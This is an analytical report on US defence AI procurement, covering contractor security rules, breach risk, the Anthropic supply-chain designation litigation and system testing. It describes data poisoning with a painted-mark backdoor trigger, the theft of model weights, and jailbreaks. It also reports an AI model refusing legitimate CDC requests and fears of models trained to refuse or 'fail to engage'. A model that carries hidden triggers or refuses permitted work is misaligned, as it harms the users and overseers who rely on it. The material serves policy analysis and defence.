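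Joint work slows when the project changes faster than the permissions. An approved agreement can cover regular updates to a model, but a new task, such as finding ships as well as vehicles, may require an amendment. If the amendment takes two months and the developers release a version every month, the German company will be about two versions behind. The AUKUS exemption removes much of this delay for British and Australian companies, but not for projects that also depend on suppliers in Germany or Poland.

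The June order added the risk that an allied company could lose access to an American model overnight. A subcontractor that used Fable to write or check code would have had to pause that work or find a replacement for the 18 days of the shutdown. The shutdown could have a lasting effect on trust, since an allied defence ministry now has a stronger reason to choose an open model that it can keep on its own computers. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit argued that the shutdown also gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, but that is less plausible given how short it was.

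Contractors can reduce some of these burdens by keeping the general model separate from the target data and the drone's software, as the start-up would for its Canadian engineer. As with classified work, keeping them separate is hardest when a fault appears only in the complete system.

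## How models, data and networks are protected at contractors

Contractors hold a lot of unclassified information that would still help a spy, such as engineering drawings, test results and repair manuals. The Pentagon requires them to protect it on their own computers, under rules separate from the clearances and approved rooms used for classified work. Officials wrote these rules mainly for documents and ordinary office networks. In December 2025 Congress ordered additional rules for AI.

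### The duty to protect unclassified information

The rules cover two kinds of information. **Federal contract information** is material that a company receives or produces under a contract and that the government does not intend to publish. **Controlled unclassified information** (CUI) is more sensitive. It is information held by the government, or by a company on its behalf, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows officials to restrict. Export-controlled technical data is often CUI.

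Clause 252.204-7012 of the defence supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires contractors with the Pentagon's controlled unclassified information (CUI) to protect it and report any cyber incident within 72 hours. The clause takes its security measures from Special Publication 800-171 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon uses the second revision, which contains 110 requirements. The Cyber AB (2026), a nonprofit that accredits the firms that assess contractors, considers multi-factor authentication the most valuable requirement, because a thief then needs more than a stolen password. Contractors must also limit which files each employee can open, log activity and fix known software flaws.

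The company scores itself against the list and enters the result in a Pentagon database. A company that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses several points for missing some requirements, so the lowest possible score is −203, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline by a compliance software vendor.

The rules limit where an AI developer can train its models. If a start-up receives drone images marked as CUI and stores them with an outside cloud service, that service must meet security requirements equivalent to a federal standard called FedRAMP Moderate. The start-up therefore cannot choose a provider on price and available processors alone.

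The clause does not automatically apply to other transactions, so officials must negotiate equivalent protections in agreements such as those with the four AI laboratories.

### Who checks the companies

The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors meet these requirements. The programme began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020. The Pentagon completed its main rule in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, and began putting CMMC levels into contracts on 10 November 2025.

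The Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the two levels now in use. At Level 1, companies with federal contract information assess themselves every year and must meet all 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, companies with controlled unclassified information assess themselves every three years against 110 requirements, and a senior official affirms each year that the company still complies. A company may put off meeting some of the 110 requirements for up to 180 days.

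On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which from 10 November 2026 would have required many companies at Level 2 to hire an independent assessor before they could win a contract. Officials must also remove Level 3, the highest level, from open calls for bids, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). The 72-hour reporting duty and the 110 requirements still apply, and government assessors still inspect selected companies.

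The number of independent certifications was growing quickly before the pause. Summit 7 (2025), a company that prepares contractors for assessment, counted 366 in early October 2025. Secureframe reports 1,074 at the end of March 2026, and the Cyber AB reports about 2,000 by mid-August, with over 110 firms authorised to carry out assessments. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), a blog post by an IT company, puts the number of companies that need one at 76,598. If that estimate is right, fewer than 3% had one by August. Assessors certified roughly 200 companies a month between March and August, and at that pace the rest would take about 30 years. The Cyber AB expected there to be enough assessors by the end of 2028, but certifying all the remaining companies by then would have required a pace about 13 times as fast.

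The Pentagon's other reason for the pause was cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a company that hires an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. By these estimates, the pause removes only about a third of the cost, because most of the money is spent on meeting the requirements. Estimates vary widely. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of SmartCert, a five-person company, said it had received a quote of just under $200,000 covering preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

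Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also objects that an assessment describes a network on one day, while attackers and the network keep changing. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes her as saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". She also complains that CMMC protects data but does little to keep a factory running during an attack. Her office received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and she said more than half supported the pause. Many of these came from companies that would save money by it, so the count is weak evidence about security.

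The Cyber AB has the opposite interest, since it depends on the certification business. Its best argument is that it assessed itself before government inspectors did, and later found that its assessment had lacked rigour. It says that a company's security staff have to report their own failures to their managers, which gives them a reason to assess themselves generously. Davies's objection does not answer this, because a self-assessment also checks a company on one day, and its examiner is less independent.

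The main deterrent against a false score is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a company that makes false claims knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Two settlements in 2026 show how it works:

- LOGZONE, a company in Alabama, paid $507,144 in June over two Navy contracts. Government assessors had given it a score of −170. The alleged failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025.
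- ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace paid $13 million in November over work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the alleged failures, including the use of an unsuitable cloud service, ran from January 2018 to October 2024.

The government did not identify a specific breach at ILC, so a company can face a penalty even if nobody is known to have stolen anything. But both cases were settlements of allegations. They came years after the alleged failures began, so a thief could have copied the files long before the government acted.

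Before the assessments were suspended, outside assessors had also been finding breaches of export law that companies did not know about, according to industry reports cited by Fuentes and colleagues.

### Small suppliers and flow-down

**Flow-down** means that a prime contractor passes a contract duty on to its subcontractors. A prime contractor that sends drawings containing CUI to a machine shop must include the cyber clause in the shop's contract, and the shop must do the same if it sends the drawings to another supplier. The Pentagon needs flow-down because it has no contract with the subcontractors, but this makes the prime contractor responsible for judging companies whose networks it does not run.

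In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for the Patriot and other missile systems, disclosed that an attacker had used a deceptive message to get into an employee's email account. According to Secureframe, the attacker could read engineering documents and possibly export-controlled data. IEH said it found no evidence that anyone had taken data out. It could have missed such evidence if its logs were poor, and readers cannot judge their quality from the disclosure.

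Prime contractors use different methods to screen suppliers. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers to prove by 30 July that they were certified, where the Pentagon's contract required it. Lockheed Martin gives suppliers with a Level 2 result a "green" rating and lets them skip a risk questionnaire. It accepts self-assessments for this purpose, so a supplier that assesses itself carelessly could skip questions that might have revealed its faults.

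The Pentagon's pause has not changed these private demands much. In a survey by Redspin, a company that employs CMMC assessors, 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided whether to. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) also reports that 76.6% of subcontractors had heard nothing from their prime contractors about the pause.

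Small suppliers complain most about unclear marking. If officials mark a whole package of drawings as CUI when only one page needs protection, every company that receives the package must protect all of it. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, told the November hearing that she could not remove the sensitive details from a drawing before sending it to a heat-treatment specialist, because the specialist needed them to do the work. If the specialist cannot afford to follow the security rules, the prime contractor may lose a supplier that is hard to replace.

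SmartCert's head told the same hearing that the Pentagon's reform task force also saw clearer marking as the best way to reduce how many companies face these costs. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) had reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes. Two witnesses proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them. This would reduce the number of copies, though Giddens pointed out that machinists would still need some printed drawings.

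### The arithmetic of a breach

More suppliers mean more networks to attack, but the effect on a secret's security depends on which parts of it each supplier holds. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 companies work on a project and each has an independent 2% chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that none is breached is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 64%.

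If 50 companies each hold a separate fiftieth of the secret, and each has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year, there will be one breach a year on average, exposing 2% of the secret. A single company holding everything would have the same expected loss, but it would have a 2% chance of losing the whole secret. Dividing the secret therefore makes a total loss almost impossible, although small losses become common.

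| Who holds the secret | Chance of at least one breach | Expected share exposed | Chance of losing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 companies, each with a separate fiftieth | 64% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| The same 50, plus an integrator with a full copy | 64% | 4% | 2% |
| 50 companies, each with a full copy | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 50 companies with separate fiftieths and shared software | 40% | 2% | 1% |

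Shared data makes the biggest difference. If every company has a full copy, any breach exposes everything, and the expected loss is 32 times as high as with separate parts. Partial sharing raises the loss less. If five companies hold each tenth of the secret, the expected loss is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Even one integrator with a full copy doubles the expected loss compared with separate parts, and someone usually needs a full copy to make the parts fit together.

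The last row assumes that half of each company's risk comes from a program they all use. A flaw in that program has a 1% chance of exposing all 50 companies at once, and each company has a separate risk of about 1%. Breaches now tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one falls to 40%. The expected loss stays at 2%, but there is now a 1% chance of losing everything. A planner who looked only at the chance of a breach would wrongly conclude that the shared program had made the project safer.

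Unequal security raises the expected loss when the weaker companies hold the more valuable parts. Suppose 40 companies have a 1% risk and ten have a 6% risk, which keeps the average at 2%. If all hold equal shares of the secret, the expected loss is still 2%. If the ten weak companies hold half of it, the expected loss rises to 3.5%. Attackers also look for weak companies, so the real risks are unlikely to be independent or to stay at their average. This supports the small suppliers' request for better marking, since one way to reduce the loss is to stop sending valuable files to companies that do not need them.

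### Stolen weights, poisoned data and altered updates

A trained model is harder to divide among contractors than a set of drawings, because a contractor that runs the model on its own computers normally needs all the weights. Ten such contractors therefore hold ten full copies. If they instead send their queries to the developer's computers, only one set of weights needs guarding, but a fault or breach at the developer can affect all ten.

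Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. With a stolen targeting model, an enemy could also test thousands of camouflage patterns in private until it found one that the model missed. Larger models are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it would take about two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about three months if the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. Even with that limit, a small vision model of 100 megabytes would take only about 13 minutes to copy. Military models that run on drones are often small, so their owners need other defences, such as encryption and strict control over who can open the file.

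Like the classification rules, the CUI rules protect some model weights but not others. They probably cover a model that a start-up trains on CUI for the Pentagon, but not a laboratory's commercial model. A contractor could therefore meet all 110 requirements for its government files and still leave its most valuable model poorly protected.

**Data poisoning** is the deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker might add pictures of tanks with a particular painted mark and label them as lorries. The trained model would recognise unmarked tanks and pass most tests, but might miss any tank with that mark. If 500 of a million training images are poisoned, an inspector who checks 1,000 at random has about a 39% chance of drawing at least one, and might not recognise it as an attack. The risk grows when a project sends labelling to outsiders, as Google did with the early Maven images.

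An attacker who alters an update can reach many customers because they trust its source. Developers can digitally sign a file so that customers can confirm who issued it and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature does not help if the attacker changed the model before the developer signed it. A customer can test each new version before using it, but this takes time and may not reveal a fault that appears only under rare conditions.

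When many contractors build on one model, a poisoned dataset or altered update ends up in all their products. Security checks on each contractor's network would probably miss it because the file arrived through an approved route. The GSA has begun to address this problem in its own purchases of language models. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that, since 19 October 2026, contractors have had to report incidents and changes to the model, and remain responsible even when another company controls it. An integrator can meet the reporting requirement only if the model's developer agrees to tell it about incidents and changes.

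President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 addresses updates more broadly. It requires national security agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Installing a new version modifies a system, so the agencies will presumably have to let developers offer updates while retaining the right to decide whether to install them.

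### The AI security framework

The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, has two main sections on AI security. Section 1512 gives the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists risks the policy must address, including data poisoning, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Congress also asked for a report on current practices and gaps by 31 August 2026.

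Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for AI and then put them into its contracts with suppliers. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists employees, supply chains, tampering and data theft among the risks the framework must cover. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefit of each new requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

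Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the requirements will apply to entities that have Pentagon contracts or agreements to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The word "agreements" appears to include other transactions, which would close the gap left by the cyber clause. But the requirements would cover a subcontractor, as Google was on Maven, only if the prime contractor had to pass them down.

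The act required a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework to take effect. CMMC took almost six years to get from an act of Congress into contracts, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's independent checks eight months later. If the AI framework took as long, it would reach contracts at the end of 2031, when the models it was written for would be long out of date.

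Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a narrower measure that could move faster. They introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026, and it is still a bill. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to issue the regulations. Large AI suppliers would then have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights, and renew the description at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Pentagon would have seven days after that to tell the armed services committees.

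The bill would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Coverage can depend on whether officials count a contract's ceiling or the money committed so far. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement would qualify at its ceiling but not at the much smaller sum the Pentagon had committed by March 2026. A small company that tunes targeting models for a prime contractor would probably fall outside the bill on either measure, even though an enemy might learn more about a particular weapon from its weights than from those of a covered company.

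## Who decides how a supplier's model may be used

Companies that supply AI models sometimes want to prohibit certain uses, while the Pentagon wants to use the models for anything the law allows. In 2026 this disagreement led Hegseth to exclude Anthropic from defence work while the armed forces were using its model Claude in a war. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

### How a developer can limit use

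A developer can restrict how its model is used by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks, or keeping control of the computers and updates the model depends on. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) how far each method applied to Claude.

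Contracts usually limit use through a usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do. Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the military used Claude. If an officer had broken the rules on a classified network, the company would probably have found out only through a leak or from another contractor.

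The military used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies, rather than the military, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Contract duties usually flow down from the Pentagon to its suppliers, but here a supplier further down the chain set conditions on what the Pentagon could do.

Developers also train models to decline some requests, which is called **refusal**. Refusals can be slower to change than a contract, which two parties can amend in a day, because removing a refusal may take further training. They are also less precise than contract terms. A lawyer can check whether a search has a warrant, but a model has only the prompt and any attached material, so it may refuse a legitimate user who asks about a sensitive subject. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public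 health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

The disputed OpenAI contract document, in which the Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates", suggests that officials see refusals as something to negotiate. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends on which requests the testers choose. A model that declines 20 of 1,000 test prompts has a refusal rate of 2%, but it may be useless to a unit whose daily work consists of the kind of task in those 20 prompts. A model can also firmly refuse to help with domestic surveillance and still have a low refusal rate, if few of the test prompts concern it. A model that almost never refuses is less likely to stop a user who is making a dangerous mistake, or an intruder with a stolen password.

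A developer has the most power over how its model is used when the model runs on its own computers. It can then monitor requests, block them or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June. It loses these powers once a copy is running on a classified network. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude after deployment. A monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

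The developer still controls the next version. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could withhold new versions or train them to refuse more tasks. Testers would notice frequent refusals but could miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of catching it.

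### The two conditions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon has its own rules for approving such weapons.

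The Pentagon's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose an AI company's managers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal.

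The two conditions are also hard to apply because their boundaries are unclear. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor can react, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Lin saw this as an offer to be flexible about the policy, without any wider claim to approve operations. Even if she is right, an officer might have to wait for a company's answer during a battle. If every supplier had its own list of banned uses, a system built from several models could safely do only what all the lists allowed.

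Anthropic makes a different argument for each of the two conditions. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". An analyst can piece together a few people's movements and contacts from scattered records, but a model could do this for millions. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if Congress never considered surveillance on that scale.

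Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The reliability argument supports a warning, or a limit that lapses once the model passes agreed tests, better than it supports a permanent ban. The surveillance argument does not weaken as models improve, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier. The Pentagon's accountability argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons, because voters cannot object to a secret programme.

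Neither side disputed that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms or that the Pentagon could then buy another model. The lawsuits concerned what else the government could do to a company that refused.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Michael and Amodei exchanged draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses.

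Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused to supply Claude without restrictions, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might force it to do so under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national defence needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

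Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the declaration would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude for payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to issue such an order.

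OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, and his criticism does not establish what OpenAI had agreed to.

A **supply-chain risk designation** is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and subcontracts. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under two laws that Congress passed in 2010 and 2018. Michael had written the supporting analysis, a four-page memo, the day before. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, accused it of seeking a veto, and cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in military systems during active operations.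 The government later traced this claim to a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had already assured the department that Anthropic did not object to such use.

On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and told him "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

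Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one challenging the use of each law. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully switch to another supplier.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing military procurement in wartime. MeriTalk explained that after these two decisions, defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere.

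### Why the courts reached different results

The final rulings came on 27 August in California and 25 September in Washington. Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under the 2018 law by two votes to one.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
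| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read the 2010 law as a defence against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future update, and that the department could no longer trust the company. Lin answered that many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that officials had given no reason to expect Anthropic to do so.

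She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law obliged him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse some tasks.

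The majority also had to decide whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas relied on past refusals and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed an overseas operation. He thought officials could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges thought Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates were enough to make the fears reasonable.

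There is little evidence of refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes that evidence as Claude's failure to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model and which Anthropic resolved. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through training, whereas Lin treated it as undisputed that the company could not technically enforce the military policy. Both statements can be true if Lin meant the version already deployed and Katsas meant later ones. In that case, Katsas needed evidence that Anthropic intended to train the two bans into a future military model, and the published accounts of his opinion mention none.

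Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 2018 law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the law did not cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

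Katsas has a fair point that a warning system that fails in battle does the same damage whatever its maker intended, but Henderson's reading limits the law's reach more effectively. If "manipulate" covers any trained limit on a model's functions, it covers practically every commercial model, because developers routinely train models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would then only have to show that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. The majority accepted the department's word on milder measures and, according to Mondaq, treated the failure to give Anthropic advance notice as harmless.

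The difference in wording explains only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit did not reject Lin's interpretation of the 2010 law, so both readings can be valid. But the judges drew opposite constitutional conclusions from the same events. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough.

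On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority's reading of the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending then.

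### The effect on contractors

The remaining exclusion is much narrower than Hegseth's original order. According to Mondaq, a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, and only from work under the relevant contract. An aircraft maker's accountants may therefore use Claude for the company's budget, but if the contract includes the ban, neither its engineers nor its subcontractors may use Claude to write the aircraft's software.

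This rule is difficult to enforce. A prime contractor usually cannot tell from a finished program which model was used to write it, so it has to rely on what its subcontractors tell it. Before promising not to use a banned product, a bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry", and a contractor must report any use it discovers later. Some companies will find it cheaper to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that they don't use it for Pentagon work.

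Officials have made the ban on Anthropic's products harder to understand. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they did not use them. The Air Force wrote to its contractors in July and reversed its position in August. In October Steptoe noted that the Pentagon still had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that the ban covered certain computer systems even when a company was not using them for a contract, which may go beyond what the law allows.

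Lawyers advise different degrees of caution. Mondaq emphasises that contractors have no duty to act without written instructions, while the National Law Review recommends treating the exclusion as an active requirement. A small supplier that depends on Pentagon work will probably follow the more cautious advice, even if the law does not require it.

### Replacing Claude

The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

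By 10 September the Pentagon had moved roughly 90% of the classified work. The original 180 days had run out on 1 September, and officials were working towards a new deadline of 30 September. The percentage does not show how hard the remaining work was to move, because a task that depends on carefully tested prompts and links to several databases may take much longer to transfer than an easy one such as summarising reports.

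The Pentagon kept Palantir's application while replacing the model beneath it, which suggests that a buyer can change one layer without replacing the whole system. But even with strong political pressure and several companies eager for the business, the change took more than six months, so in a shorter war the Pentagon would have had to fight with the model it already had.

On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, which does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two conditions described in Lin's ruling. He may have meant the company's commercial terms, but if he meant the military policy, his account conflicts with the court record.

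### Whether more suppliers mean more control

The May 2026 agreements for classified networks covered seven firms at first, and the Pentagon then added Oracle. Several of the eight supply cloud services or processors, so not all of them offer an alternative to Claude. The agreements should contain the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered in January for all AI service contracts. This clause determines what the Pentagon may do under the contract, but it does not by itself remove refusals a developer has trained into its model.

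Having several model suppliers reduces the leverage of each. A supplier can insist on a condition only if the Pentagon would rather accept the condition than lose the model. If any given developer has a 30% chance of rejecting a particular term, a Pentagon with one developer has a 30% chance of being left without a supplier. With four developers who decide independently, the chance is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

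However, employees and rival companies influence a developer's decision. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and Google's staff had pressured the company into leaving Project Maven in 2018. If employees at several laboratories objected to the same use, the Pentagon could lose more than one supplier at once. But a company that expects its rivals to sign has less reason to hold out.

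A supplier can also recover its leverage, even when the Pentagon has several others, if none of them can match its model. In April 2026, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos. Michael later described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws.

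Adding suppliers reduces their leverage over the Pentagon faster than it increases the Pentagon's control over the models. Signing four contracts instead of one does not show officials how any of the models was trained, let them stop a model from refusing tasks they want done, or guarantee them the next version. They gain control over a model when they can keep running the copy they have, test replacements thoroughly and have a second model ready for the same task. All of this costs money, and testers have to find the faults and refusals of each extra model.

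Officials can also put pressure on a supplier through their power to designate it, even if no other company can do the job. A company that rejects the Pentagon's terms now risks losing other defence contractors as customers too. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of government measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total revenue in 2026 by billions of dollars.

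That threat is most serious for companies that depend on military work. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, less than two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit. A company with many commercial customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms or avoid military work from the start, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

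## How a system built by several companies is tested and approved

A buyer that did not train a model has to learn how it behaves mainly from tests. Testing of a military AI system normally starts with the companies that made its parts and ends with troops using the complete system. Security officials and lawyers must also approve the system, and a weapon that chooses its own targets needs a further review by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

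### From the laboratory to the troops

Suppose three companies supply software for an armed drone. The first company's model detects vehicles, the second's identifies them and the third's tracks them. An integrator combines the three products into a targeting aid.

Each company tests its own part first, usually on data it has chosen. The programme office sees the results that the contract requires the company to deliver. These may leave out versions that did badly, which can make a product look better than it is even if the company is honest. If a company trains 20 versions that are each right 95% of the time, and tests each on a different set of 400 images, the best will typically score about 97%.

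In **developmental tests**, government engineers check the system against its technical requirements, on instrumented ranges and in simulation. They can guard against inflated scores by keeping test images that no supplier has seen. But if a supplier withholds its training data, they cannot rule out that the model was trained on near-copies of those images. Laboratory results can also be a poor guide to performance in the field. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the best object detectors for small devices such as drones perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

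In **operational tests**, troops like those who will use the system try it under realistic conditions. They judge the system as a whole, so a supplier has little chance to hide a poor result, but they may not be able to tell which part failed unless each supplier shares its logs.

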